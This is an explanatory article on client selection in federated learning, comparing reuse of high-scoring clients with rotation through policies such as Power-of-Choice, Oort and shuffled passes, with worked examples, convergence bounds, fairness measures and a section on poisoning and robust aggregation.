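# Client selection in federated learning: reusing reliable clients, rotating clients, and what each means for accuracy and security

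## What is client selection, and how do reuse and rotation differ?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. A central server sends the model to phones, hospitals, banks or other data holders, and each trains it on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and introduced the algorithm from which most later work starts. Google uses federated learning to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard.

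In federated learning, clients are the data holders, and a round is one cycle in which the server sends out the model, clients train it, and the server combines the results. The clients that take part in a round are its cohort, and client selection is the rule the server uses to choose them. Under a reuse policy, the server chooses clients again if they scored well in earlier rounds, while under a rotation policy it spreads participation across the client population. The choice of policy affects what data the model learns from, how quickly it learns, and how many chances an attacker gets to damage it.

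### One round of federated averaging

The algorithm that McMahan and colleagues introduced is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Suppose there are $K$ clients and client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples. The server draws a random cohort $S$ of $m = \max(C \cdot K, 1)$ clients, where $C$ is the fraction of the population that it wants in each round, and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Each client splits its data into batches of size $B$ and goes through them $E$ times. After every batch it moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the model's error on that batch:

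$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss (the measure of error), $\nabla \ell$ its gradient, $b$ the batch and $\eta$ the step size. The client then uploads its new weights $w^k$, and the server takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{n_S} w^k, \qquad n_S = \sum_{k \in S} n_k$$

If three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples return 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5 for a model weight, its new value is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.4. The next round starts from this value.

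A server has several reasons not to ask every client to take part in every round. McMahan and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding clients beyond a certain point. They also expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, which would make communication a much greater constraint than computation. Large cohorts also suffer from stragglers, since a round that waits for everyone lasts as long as its slowest client takes. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), describes a common remedy, which is to ask 1.3 times as many clients as needed and keep the updates that arrive first. This is itself a kind of selection rule, because it gives owners of newer phones more influence on the model.

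Small cohorts can also lower accuracy. Halleryd, Sinaei and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Client Selection for Communication Efficient Federated Learning*, compared training with 3 of 20 clients per round to training with all 20. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, uploads fell from 289 to 45 megabytes, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 91.8% under the best of the three selection rules they tried. On a harder task, photographs in 50 classes, accuracy fell from 59.8% to 53.2%.

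### Phones and hospitals

Researchers call learning among organisations cross-silo and learning among consumer devices cross-device. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, put the usual number of organisations at under a hundred. These organisations are almost always online, and the server can address each by name and include all of them in every round. Phone populations start at around a million, and Avent and colleagues put the typical cohort, the group selected for a round, at 50 to 5,000 devices. A phone usually takes part only while it is idle, charging and on free wi-fi, and 5% or more of a cohort can be expected to drop out.

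How often a client takes part depends on the size of the population. Avent and colleagues assumed that a phone would probably take part once in the training of a given model. At Google, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, estimated populations of 0.8 to 16.6 million phones per language task and used cohorts of at least 6,500. With a million phones, 3,000 rounds and cohorts of 6,500, each phone would take part about 20 times on average. In a group of 20 hospitals with five selected per round, each hospital would take part every fourth round on average.

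To select clients by past performance, a server needs a record of each one. It can keep these records for 20 hospitals, but in the cross-device setting that Avent and colleagues describe, it has no client identifiers to link them to. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) adds that the server has limited control over which devices participate.

Gboard rotates clients to protect privacy. Differential privacy is a formal limit on how much a model can reveal about any one user, and for the training algorithm that Google adopted, the limit is tighter when each phone takes part rarely and at long intervals. Google therefore put a timer on the phones that kept each one out of training for a set period after its turn. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes this policy as sampling without replacement. For the Spanish model, a 24-hour timer kept any phone's turns at least 313 rounds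 apart, against a theoretical maximum of about 647. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Google system in which phones upload encrypted data and training runs on servers, inside secure hardware that the operator cannot look into. The schedule can give every device the same number of turns, as far apart as possible, which is nearly pure rotation, although the phones no longer do the training.

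### Uneven data and harmful clients

The server's choice of clients would matter little for accuracy if all clients held similar data. Let $F_k(w)$ be the model's average loss on client $k$'s data and $f(w)$ its average loss on all clients' combined data. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when examples are assigned to clients at random, so that the expected value of $F_k(w)$ is $f(w)$. Otherwise, they are non-IID, and $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of $f$.

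Avent and colleagues list several ways in which clients' data can differ. Clients may see different labels, as with kangaroos, which are found in Australia and in zoos. The same label may look different, as with parked cars that are covered in snow in one region and dry in another. Clients may label the same input differently because people's tastes differ, write the same words in different handwriting, or hold very different amounts of data. Availability also skews the data, because phones charge at night and the hour at which the server trains therefore determines which longitudes are represented. Selection bias is the gap between what the model learns from the selected clients' data and what it would learn from the whole population's data. It would be large if a server always selected the same five city hospitals.

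A malicious client deliberately sends updates that damage the model, and researchers call it Byzantine when they assume it can send any update at all. Such damage is generally called poisoning. The attacker can tamper with the training data and then train normally, or manipulate the update itself, which gives more control. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy overall, while a targeted attack changes the model's behaviour on only a few inputs, so measuring overall accuracy doesn't reveal it. Many targeted attacks plant a backdoor, a response that the attacker can trigger later. In Avent and colleagues' example, training images of green cars carry a small visual mark and the label "bird", and the trained model then classifies any green car with the mark as a bird. Other backdoors need no mark, and the model classifies every green car as a bird.

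A corrupted client has noisy or mislabelled data, whether by accident or on purpose. Accidental causes may include a poor camera or a user tapping the wrong button. The server receives only the client's update, and an update that points in an odd direction is often not enough to distinguish sabotage from accidental errors, or either from an honest client with unusual data.

Robust aggregation is a defence applied after client selection. It replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. Suppose five clients return 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 for some weight. The plain average is 10.84, far from any honest value. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed the trimmed mean, which, for each weight in the model, drops the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the rest. With $\beta = 0.2$, the server drops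 0.9 and 50 and gets 1.1.

If a second attacker replaces the 1.2 with another 50, the same rule drops 0.9 and one of the 50s, and the average of the remaining 1.0, 1.1 and 50 is 17.4. A $\beta$ of 0.4 would still remove both 50s, leaving only the middle value, 1.1, but no rule of this kind works once attackers supply three of the five values. So the protection depends on which clients the selection rule puts in the cohort.

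Yin and colleagues proved that for strongly convex losses the trimmed mean has error on the order of $\alpha/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{nm}$, where $\alpha$ is the Byzantine fraction of $m$ machines with $n$ examples each, and that no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes all the data come from one distribution. With non-IID data, the 0.9 that the server discarded may have come from the only hospital that treats a rare disease. Avent and colleagues point to experiments in which several robust rules gave little protection against poisoning in federated learning.

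### What makes a client "good"

A reuse policy needs a score for selecting clients, and researchers have proposed at least four criteria for that score. The hospitals and numbers in this table are invented.

| Hospital | Loss of the current model on its data | Agreement with the overall update | Time per round | Rounds on record without a suspicious update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: common cases, new hardware | 0.4 | 0.9 | 20 s | 5 |
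| B: common cases, old hardware | 0.3 | 1.1 | 90 s | 40 |
| C: rare disease | 2.0 | −0.2 | 60 s | 10 |
| D: mislabelled scans | 2.6 | −0.7 | 25 s | 2 |

If the server picks two clients, four reasonable criteria for merit produce four different cohorts. Picking the most informative clients, those on whose data the model still does badly, gives C and D. Picking the most accurate gives A and B, picking the fastest gives A and D, and picking those with a clean record gives B and C.

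High loss is the score behind Power-of-Choice and, together with speed, behind *Oort* (2020), two of the best-known selection methods. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, give a common form, for a client with a set $B_i$ of examples:

$$|B_i| \sqrt{\frac{1}{|B_i|} \sum_{k \in B_i} \text{Loss}(k)^2}$$

It grows with the amount of data a client has and the model's error on them, and it takes little extra computation because the client already computes the losses during training. Hospital D is a problem for this measure. *VARS-FL* (2026) objects more generally that high loss may only show that a client's data are far from everyone else's, which does not make them useful to the shared model. Wrong labels also raise the loss.

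Other scores reward accuracy or agreement instead. Fu and colleagues describe two methods, FOLB and FedPNS, that compute the inner product of a client's gradient with the overall gradient and drop the client if the result is negative. If the overall gradient is (1, 1), a client with (−2, 1) scores −1 and is dropped, while a client with (1, 0.9) scores 1.9 and stays. The same survey also lists a method that ignores clients whose models differ too little from the global model, on the grounds that their updates add nothing. That method would tend to keep the client that FOLB drops. Security work mostly favors agreement. Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning*, describe a method in which the server uses its own data to test each uploaded model and gives inaccurate models less weight. They report that performance held up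 when 10 of 50 clients were malicious.

Speed is easier to measure. In FedCS, a method from 2019, clients estimate how long a round will take them, and the server leaves out those that would miss a deadline. According to Németh and colleagues, this could halve the time needed to reach a given accuracy. The slow clients may then never take part, which Smestad (2023) discusses under fairness in *A Systematic Literature Review on Client Selection in Federated Learning*. That review sorted 47 studies by their main concern: 23 dealt with differences between clients, 13 with resources, 8 with communication costs and 3 with fairness, so none had security as its main concern.

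For security, the server can select clients by their record. It keeps a trust score for each client, based on whether the client's past updates appeared honest or harmful, and prefers clients with good scores. *A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Gouissem, Chkirbene and Hamila, 2023) treats selection for security as separate from selection for performance and selection for resources.

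*EvoCSFL* (2026) divides selection methods into random ones, history-based ones and probe-based ones, where a probe is a short trial run that measures a client's present state. A server that only probes doesn't use past rounds to score clients, but it can still select the same clients repeatedly because fast machines usually stay fast. If the server instead favours clients with high loss, selection tends to rotate, because the model usually does better on a client's data after that client takes part, which lowers the client's score and moves others up. A rule's name is therefore a poor guide to how far it concentrates participation.

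### Measuring how evenly clients take part

Uniform random selection is the usual baseline and a form of rotation. With $N$ clients and a cohort of $M$, each client has probability $M/N$ of being selected in each round, regardless of its history. But random draws are uneven over short periods. If the server draws 10 of 100 clients each round, a given client has a $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, chance of sitting out ten rounds in a row and a 26% chance of taking part more than once in those rounds. In a shuffled pass, the server puts the 100 clients in random order and takes the next ten each round, so each client appears exactly once in ten rounds.

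Participation counts put numbers on this. Let $f_i$ be the number of rounds in which client $i$ took part. One measure is the variance of the $f_i$. Another is the Gini coefficient, familiar from statistics on income, which is 0 when all counts are equal and approaches 1 as one client takes everything. *Client Selection Strategies for Federated Semantic Communications in Heterogeneous IoT Networks* (2025) gives it in a form that is easy to work out by hand, with the counts in ascending order:

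$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{K} i f_i}{K \sum_{i=1}^{K} f_i} - \frac{K+1}{K}$$

Selecting two of ten clients per round for ten rounds gives 20 turns in total. A fixed cohort gives two clients ten turns each and the others none, so $G = 2(9 \times 10 + 10 \times 10)/(10 \times 20) - 1.1 = 0.8$.

| Policy | Counts | Variance | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cohort | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | 16 | 0.80 |
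| Uniform random (a typical outcome) | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| Two shuffled passes | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed cohort scores 0.8 rather than 1 because two clients share the places. In general, the maximum score is $1 - M/N$. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) also reports a selection gap, which adds up how far each client's selection count is from an equal share and divides the total by the number of rounds. The gaps for the three policies are 3.2, 1.0 and 0.

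Halleryd and colleagues selected 3 of 20 clients per round, so the Gini coefficient for participation could be at most 0.85. On the digits task, Power-of-Choice had a mean Gini of 0.47 and an accuracy of 91.8%, while a rule that picked the clients whose models least resembled the global one had a mean Gini of 0.59 and an accuracy of 76.4%. They conclude that even participation helps the model generalise. That may well be right, but they compared only three rules, which differ in more than evenness. They also left out random selection because they considered its results irreproducible, though a fixed random seed would have made them reproducible. After 350 rounds, random selection should have had a Gini of about 0.07, so both rules were much closer to reuse than random selection would have been.

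The Gini coefficient can be moderate even when some clients are excluded entirely. Under Power-of-Choice, the server almost never selected certain clients again after two opening rounds in which everyone took part. These clients held only four or five of the ten digits, their data was easy for the model to classify, and their loss stayed too low for them to be selected. The coefficient also doesn't reflect the order of turns. A server that used each pair of clients for two rounds in a row and then never again would finish with a Gini of 0. Xu and colleagues therefore track two other numbers for Gboard, the most turns any phone has had and the fewest rounds between two turns of the same phone.

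## What does a model gain when useful clients are chosen again and again?

Random selection ignores what the model still has to learn. *VARS-FL* points out that a client with rare but important data is no more likely to be chosen than one whose data the model already handles well. The model might learn faster if the server could tell these clients apart and choose the first more often. Power-of-Choice and Oort both use the loss to distinguish them.

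### Power-of-Choice

Cho, Wang and Joshi (2022), in *Towards Understanding Biased Client Selection in Federated Learning*, borrowed an idea from queueing, where a dispatcher looks at $d$ random queues and sends the next job to the shortest. With $K$ clients and a cohort of $m$, a round of Power-of-Choice starts like this:

1. The server draws $d$ candidates at random. Client $k$'s chance depends on $p_k$, its share of all the data.
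2. The server sends the candidates the current model, and each returns its average loss on its own data.
3. The server picks the $m$ candidates with the highest losses, and these clients train.

This version needs no record of earlier rounds, so in principle it would also work with phones that the server cannot identify.

The more candidates the server draws, the more strongly selection favors clients with high losses. If $d = m$, every candidate trains and selection is random. If $d = K$, the same few clients train for as long as their losses stay highest. For values in between, suppose 100 clients hold equal amounts of data and three train per round. The client with the highest loss trains whenever the server draws it as a candidate, which happens 6% of the time with $d = 6$ and 50% of the time with $d = 50$, compared with 3% under random selection. A candidate is selected only if at least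 $d - m$ other candidates have lower losses, so the $d - m$ clients with the lowest losses cannot train in that round. This excludes three clients with $d = 6$ and 47 with $d = 50$. Halleryd and colleagues, who saw some clients drop out of training almost entirely, used $d = 10$ and $m = 3$ with only 20 clients, which excluded seven of the 20 in every round.

### Faster convergence and a bias that stays

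Cho and colleagues, in their 2020 preprint, proved a bound on the error under any selection rule. Let $F_k^*$ be the lowest loss that client $k$ could reach with a model of its own, so that $F_k(w) - F_k^*$ is its room for improvement. The selection skew compares the selected clients' average room for improvement with the population's:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in S}\left(F_k(w) - F_k^*\right)\right]}{\sum_{k} p_k\left(F_k(w) - F_k^*\right)}$$

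If two clients of equal size have 2.0 and 0.5 left to gain, the population average is 1.25. Always picking the first client gives a skew of 2.0/1.25 = 1.6, compared with 1 for random selection.

The skew changes as the model changes, so the bound uses two fixed values: $\bar\rho$, the lowest the skew can be for any weights, and $\tilde\rho$, the highest it can be when the losses are measured at the best shared model $w^*$. After $T$ training steps,

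$$\mathbb{E}[f(w^{(T)})] - f^* \le \frac{1}{T+\gamma}\left[\frac{4L\left(32\tau^2G^2 + \sigma^2/m\right)}{3\mu^2\bar\rho} + \frac{8L^2\Gamma}{\mu^2} + \frac{L\gamma\lVert w^{(0)} - w^*\rVert^2}{2}\right] + \frac{8L\Gamma}{3\mu}\left(\frac{\tilde\rho}{\bar\rho} - 1\right)$$

$f^*$ is the loss of the best shared model, $\tau$ is the number of steps a client takes per round, $G$ is a cap on the size of gradients, and $\sigma^2$ is their noise. $L$ and $\mu$ describe how sharply the losses curve, and $\gamma = 4L/\mu$. $\Gamma$ is the average gap between a client's loss under the best shared model and its loss under a model of its own, which measures how much clients' data conflict.

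Everything in the square brackets shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. A preference for high-loss clients raises $\bar\rho$, which makes the first fraction smaller and the bound tighter at any point in training. The last term measures selection bias and doesn't contain $T$, so further training never removes it. Even under the best shared model, some clients have higher losses because their data are harder or unusual, and a server that keeps choosing them pulls the model away from $w^*$ in their favour. The term is zero under random selection, where $\bar\rho = \tilde\rho = 1$, and when $\Gamma = 0$, because then one model suits every client. With $\bar\rho = 1.5$ and $\tilde\rho = 1.8$, the first fraction is a third smaller than under random selection, and the bias term is 0.2 times $8L\Gamma/3\mu$.

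The bound supports a speedup smaller than a factor of $\bar\rho$, because only one of the three fractions in the brackets contains $\bar\rho$ and the other two limit the gain. The proof also assumes strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point, but the losses of neural networks are not strongly convex. *Balancing Client Participation in Federated Learning Using AoI* (2025) uses the same ratio and cautions that the ratio alone does not determine which selection policy is better.

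In the simplest simulations, with 30 clients and quadratic losses, a larger $d$ sped up convergence but raised the final error, as the theory predicts. With 100 clients and $d = 15$, training was faster than under random selection and the bias was negligible. Cho and colleagues suspect that the bias stays small in practice because the skew falls during training.

They then trained a neural network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes, with 100 clients and strongly non-IID data. They also tested two variants that need less computation. In the first, candidates estimate their loss from a single batch. In the second, the server uses the loss each client reported the last time it trained, and treats clients that haven't trained yet as having infinite loss.

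| Selection | Clients trained per round | Rounds to 60% accuracy | Computing time per round | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 172 | 0.43 s | 71.2% |
| Random | 3 | 234 | 0.36 s | 64.9% |
| Power-of-Choice, $d = 6$ | 3 | 89 | 0.48 s | 76.5% |
| Loss from one batch, $d = 6$ | 3 | 80 | 0.37 s | 76.6% |
| Last reported loss, $d = 50$ | 3 | 98 | 0.37 s | 76.6% |

Multiplying the number of rounds by the time per round gives 84 seconds of computing for random selection with three clients, 43 for Power-of-Choice and 30 for the one-batch variant. These figures leave out communication, and with $d = 6$ twice as many clients have to download the model. Power-of-Choice with three clients was also more accurate than random selection with ten.

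When clients' data were fairly similar, accuracy rose with $d$ and then levelled off, but when the data differed more, $d = 6$ did better than larger values. This fits the bias term, in which $\Gamma$ multiplies the effect of the skew.

### Oort: memory, speed and exploration

Power-of-Choice ignores how long a client takes to train. *Oort*, which Fan Lai and colleagues built at the University of Michigan, covers speed as well. After each turn the server stores the client's losses and training time, and from these it computes

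$$\text{Util}(i) = V_i \times \begin{cases}(t_0/t_i)^a & \text{if } t_i > t_0\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $V_i$ is the loss score given earlier (the number of examples times the root mean square of their losses), $t_i$ is client $i$'s training time, $t_0$ the preferred length of a round and $a$ the strength of the penalty, which was 2 in the experiments.

The first factor, statistical utility, uses the loss on each example to approximate the size of its gradient, meaning how strongly the example would move the model. Importance sampling theory recommends choosing data in proportion to gradient size, but computing a gradient for every example would take an extra pass over the data. The server can use losses instead because a large loss often comes with a large gradient. Power-of-Choice considers the amount of data only when it draws candidates, then ranks them by average loss.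 In Halleryd and colleagues' experiment with photographs, the three clients with the least data were among those the method selected most often.

The second factor penalises slow clients but doesn't reward fast ones, since a client that finishes early still has to wait for the others. Suppose the invented hospitals A and C from the table above hold equal amounts of data, and each hospital's loss is the same on all its examples. With a preferred round of 20 seconds, hospital A (loss 0.4, 20 seconds) scores 0.4 per example, and hospital C, with the rare disease (loss 2.0, 60 seconds), scores 2.0 × (20/60)² = 0.22. With a preferred round of 30 seconds, C scores 0.5 and A still scores 0.4.

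A fixed preference for short rounds could keep out slow clients with valuable data. To prevent this, the server increases the preferred round length $t_0$ whenever the total utility of the last 20 rounds is lower than that of the 20 before. Lai and colleagues found that this adjustment improved final accuracy by 2.4 to 3.1%.

A client's stored score goes out of date as the model changes, and an untried client has no score. This gives the server a multi-armed bandit problem, a trade-off between exploiting clients that have scored well and exploring others that may turn out better. Oort's rule does some of both in every round.

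To explore, the server reserves a share $\varepsilon$ of the places in each round for untried clients, choosing fast devices first where it can guess their speed. The share starts at 90% and falls by 2% of its value per round until it reaches 20%. With cohorts of 100, that takes about 75 rounds, and roughly 3,500 clients get a first turn in that time. After that, each round includes 20 new clients. In the largest of the Oort experiments, with 1.66 million clients, 500 rounds at this pace would reach about 12,000 clients, or 0.7% of the population, while random selection would reach up to 50,000.

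For clients that have already taken part, the server adds a bonus for absence to the statistical utility before applying the speed penalty:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \log R}{L_i}}$$

Here $R$ is the current round and $L_i$ is the last round in which client $i$ took part. In round 100, with natural logarithms, a client that last took part in round 5 gets a bonus of 0.30, and one that last took part in round 99 gets 0.07. Bonuses of this size can change the ranking only if the utilities are on a similar scale.

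The server then fills the remaining places at random from a pool of high-utility clients. If there are 80 places and the client ranked 80th has a utility of 10, every client with a utility above 9.5 (95% of 10) enters the pool. The server draws 80 of them with probability proportional to utility, so the exact ranking matters little. In the experiments, it also stopped exploiting any client that had taken part more than ten times, mainly to guard against corrupted clients.

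A server can try less-used clients without reserving places for exploration. In *HeteRo-Select*, Masud, Jahin and Hasan (2025) select client $k$ with probability proportional to $\exp(S_k/\tau)$. The score $S_k$ runs from 0 to 1 and combines loss with bonuses for unusual updates, few past turns and long absence. The temperature $\tau$ falls by half during training. If it starts at 0.5, a client scoring 1 is at first about seven times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0, and by the end about 55 times as likely. They added the bonuses because, they argue, rules based only on loss concentrate on a few clients, so the model overfits to those clients' data and accuracy dips in late rounds.

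### What Oort saved, and how

The published version of *Oort* (2021) reports that training reached its target accuracy 1.2 to 14.1 times faster than with random selection, and final accuracy was 1.3% to 9.8% better. All clients were honest in these runs. The data came from real users, but 68 graphics processors simulated the devices, using speeds measured on real phones.

Lai and colleagues split each speedup into two factors, one for fewer rounds and one for shorter rounds. The 14.1-fold speedup came from an image task, which needed 4.8 times fewer rounds, each 2.9 times shorter. On Reddit comments, training was 8.4 times faster, but the number of rounds fell only 1.3-fold and the rest came from faster devices. On speech commands, the smallest dataset, with 2,618 clients, both factors were 1.1.

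The speedup also depends on the training method. It was 14.1 with Prox, which keeps clients' models close to the shared one, but 5.8 on the same task with YoGi, a more advanced way for the server to apply the updates. The target was the highest accuracy that Prox reached with random selection. Learning curves flatten near their maximum, so a lower target would probably have produced smaller speedups.

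A further experiment on this image task, using YoGi, put a price on equal participation. The server replaced each client's utility with

$$(1-f) \times \text{Util}(i) + f \times (u_{\max} - u_i)$$

where $u_i$ is how much client $i$ has already contributed and $u_{\max}$ is the most that any client has. At $f = 0$ only utility counts, and at $f = 1$ the clients with the fewest turns go first.

| Selection | Variance of rounds per client | Final accuracy | Hours to target accuracy |
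|---|---|---|---|
| $f = 0$ (utility only) | 6.52 | 64.2% | 5.8 |
| $f = 0.25$ | 5.10 | 62.4% | 6.1 |
| $f = 0.5$ | 2.03 | 59.7% | 13.1 |
| $f = 0.75$ | 0.65 | 58.6% | 25.4 |
| $f = 1$ (fewest turns first) | 0.31 | 57.2% | 30.1 |
| Random selection | 0.39 | 57.3% | 36.3 |

Selection by utility alone was about six times faster than random selection and 6.9 points more accurate. Raising $f$ to 0.25 added only 18 minutes of training time, but it lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and improved evenness only slightly. Most of the improvement in evenness came between $f = 0.25$ and $f = 0.75$, where the variance fell from 5.10 to 0.65 and the training time quadrupled.

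Much of the time saved came from device speed rather than from what the clients' data taught the model. In the earlier breakdown for the same task and method, training with Oort took 1.8 times fewer rounds, and each round was 3.2 times shorter. Fewer rounds alone would have cut training from 36.3 hours to about 20, but with shorter rounds as well it took 5.8. Device speed also explains why training at $f = 1$ was still six hours faster than under random selection, at practically the same accuracy. The server no longer ranked clients by utility, but it still gave first turns to fast devices.

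The table shows how much equal participation reduces performance when every client is honest. Lai and colleagues tested mislabelled data in a separate experiment, but did not vary $f$ there. Testing whether equal participation protects a model would require repeating each row with malicious clients in the population. The measured reduction also combines the effects of two changes, because a server at $f = 1$ both spreads the turns evenly and stops using the losses to choose clients. A policy that rotates clients while selecting for diverse data might reduce performance less.

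### Later comparisons

Recent tests give Oort mixed support and are harder on Power-of-Choice. Balivada, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Selection Methodology For Efficient Federated Learning*, ran both against random selection on image tasks. These are some of their accuracies with federated averaging:

| Task | Random | Power-of-Choice | Oort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes), least skewed split | 67.8% | 47.8% | 65.4% |
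| CIFAR-10, most skewed split | 54.7% | 24.5% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 15.3% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| FEMNIST (handwriting, 3,597 writers) | 81.3% | 80.3% | 80.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, mixed skew, 5 of 50 clients per round | 85.6% | 80.3% | 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, about one class per client, 5 of 50 | 70.2% | 58.1% | 59.5% |

Oort was more accurate than random selection in seven of the 14 federated-averaging settings, and Power-of-Choice was more accurate than random selection in two. The largest drops in accuracy relative to random selection came with very skewed data, where $\Gamma$ and hence the bias term should be large. When each client holds about one class, a cohort of five covers five classes at most, and favoring high-loss clients probably fills the cohort with clients that hold the same class, the one the model predicts worst. On a less skewed Fashion-MNIST split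 with 15 of 100 clients per round, Power-of-Choice and random selection both scored about 85%.

Balivada and colleagues were promoting their own method, Terraform, and had no incentive to tune the competing methods. They also compared accuracy but not training time, which leaves out Oort's main advantage. Still, none of their results show a ten-point gain like the one in the original Power-of-Choice experiments.

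In a test with few clients, the selection rule made little difference to accuracy. *Agentic Federated Learning* (Jarczewski, Talasso et al., 2026) used a language model to decide how many of 25 clients to include in each round, and it chose 5 to 12 on average. After 50 rounds on strongly skewed CIFAR-10 data, accuracy was 35 to 39% with Power-of-Choice, 36 to 39% with random selection and 38 to 39% with Oort. On handwritten digits, Oort reached about 97% and the other two 95 to 97%.

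Favouring clients with high loss has worked better in traffic prediction. In *Active Client Selection in Federated Trajectory Prediction with Uncertainty-Awareness and Heterogeneous Complexity*, Xie, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast where nearby vehicles will go. Training converged faster when the server favoured vehicles whose data the model predicted poorly. Another of their rules favours vehicles whose scenes have medium uncertainty, since at some junctions even a perfect model couldn't predict which way a car will turn. In their algorithm, though, all candidates train before the server chooses among their updates, so the vehicles save no computation.

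Whether leaving clients out helps a model depends on what is unusual about their data. In *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026) compared random selection from all 100 clients with random selection that excluded clients with flawed data. When 10% of the clients held only some of the classes, excluding them made training converge in fewer rounds but lowered accuracy. When 80% of the clients had wrong labels, excluding them raised accuracy. The researchers then scored each client by testing its model on the server's data. Missing classes and wrong labels both lowered the score, so the server could not use it to distinguish the two problems.

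### Fine-tuning language models

The evidence on language models is thin. *Assortment of Attention Heads* (Venkatesha, Kundu and Panda, 2025) fine-tuned T5-small, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In each of 100 rounds, the server selected the two clients, out of 100, whose last known loss was furthest above the global model's. Accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 74.0% under random selection, but both runs took five rounds to reach 70%.

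Venkatesha and colleagues had spread the data evenly over the clients, so the gain can't have come from giving extra turns to clients with rare data. Part of it may have come from reaching every client. The server assigned every untried client a high starting loss. If that value was above all real losses, the server made a single pass through all 100 clients in the first 50 rounds before returning to any of them. Under random selection, a client has a 13% chance of never taking part in 100 rounds. The single pass would also explain why the two runs were equally fast at first, since after five rounds the server would not yet have used any measured loss to choose between clients.

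*Adaptive Federated LoRA in Heterogeneous Wireless Networks with Independent Sampling* (2025) describes a server that sets each client's selection probability and the size of its LoRA update to minimise total training time on devices with unequal processors and connections. In its experiments, fine-tuning was significantly faster than with existing methods.

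## When does rotating clients produce a better model?

A server that keeps selecting the same clients can settle on the wrong model no matter how long it trains. Suppose ten clients train a model with a single weight $w$, and client $k$'s loss is $(w - c_k)^2/2$, which is lowest at $w = c_k$. Eight clients have $c_k = 0$ and the other two have $c_k = 10$, so the average loss across all ten is lowest at $w = 2$. In each round, the server picks five clients and moves the weight a fraction $a$ of the way towards the average of their $c_k$.

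If the server always picks the same five clients from the group of eight, the weight settles at 0. If it picks the five clients with the highest losses, the weight overshoots and settles at 4, because as long as $w$ is below 5, that cohort contains both clients with $c_k = 10$ and its average is 4. This is the lasting bias in Cho and colleagues' bound. A random cohort contains none, one or both of those two clients, with probabilities 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9, so its average is 0, 2 or 4. The mean of these averages is the correct value, 2, but their standard deviation is 1.33 and the weight never stops moving.

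In a shuffled pass, the server uses five random clients in one round and the other five in the next. The two cohort averages are then 0 and 4, 2 and 2, or 4 and 0, and their mean is always exactly 2. If the first average is too high by $e$, the second is too low by $e$, and after both rounds

$$w_{\text{after}} - 2 = (1-a)^2 (w_{\text{before}} - 2) - a^2 e$$

A single random round adds an error of $a e$, while a whole pass adds only $a^2 e$.

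| Selection | Weight settles around | Standard deviation, $a = 0.1$ | Standard deviation, $a = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cohort from the eight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five highest losses | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random cohorts | 2 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Shuffled passes (at the end of a pass) | 2 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

With $a = 1$ the weight would jump to each cohort's average, and the standard deviation would be 1.33 under both random selection and shuffled passes. So the errors cancel only if clients move the model a little at a time.

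### Shuffled passes

Malinovsky, Horváth and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning with Regularized Client Participation*, analysed this policy for any number of clients. The server splits $M$ clients into cohorts of $C$, so a pass takes $R = M/C$ rounds. Each client goes once through its $N$ examples in shuffled order with step size $\gamma$. After $T$ passes,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert w_T - w^* \rVert^2 \le (1-\gamma\mu)^{NRT} \lVert w_0 - w^* \rVert^2 + \frac{2\gamma^2}{\mu}\sigma^2$$

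where $\mu$ describes how sharply the losses curve and $\sigma^2$ how far differences between clients and between examples push the model off course during a pass. The first term is what remains of the starting error. The second is the scatter, and it is proportional to $\gamma^2$, whereas with independent random cohorts it is proportional to $\gamma$. Longer training allows smaller steps, so the bound falls as $1/T^2$ instead of $1/T$. Ten times as many passes would shrink it roughly a hundredfold rather than tenfold.

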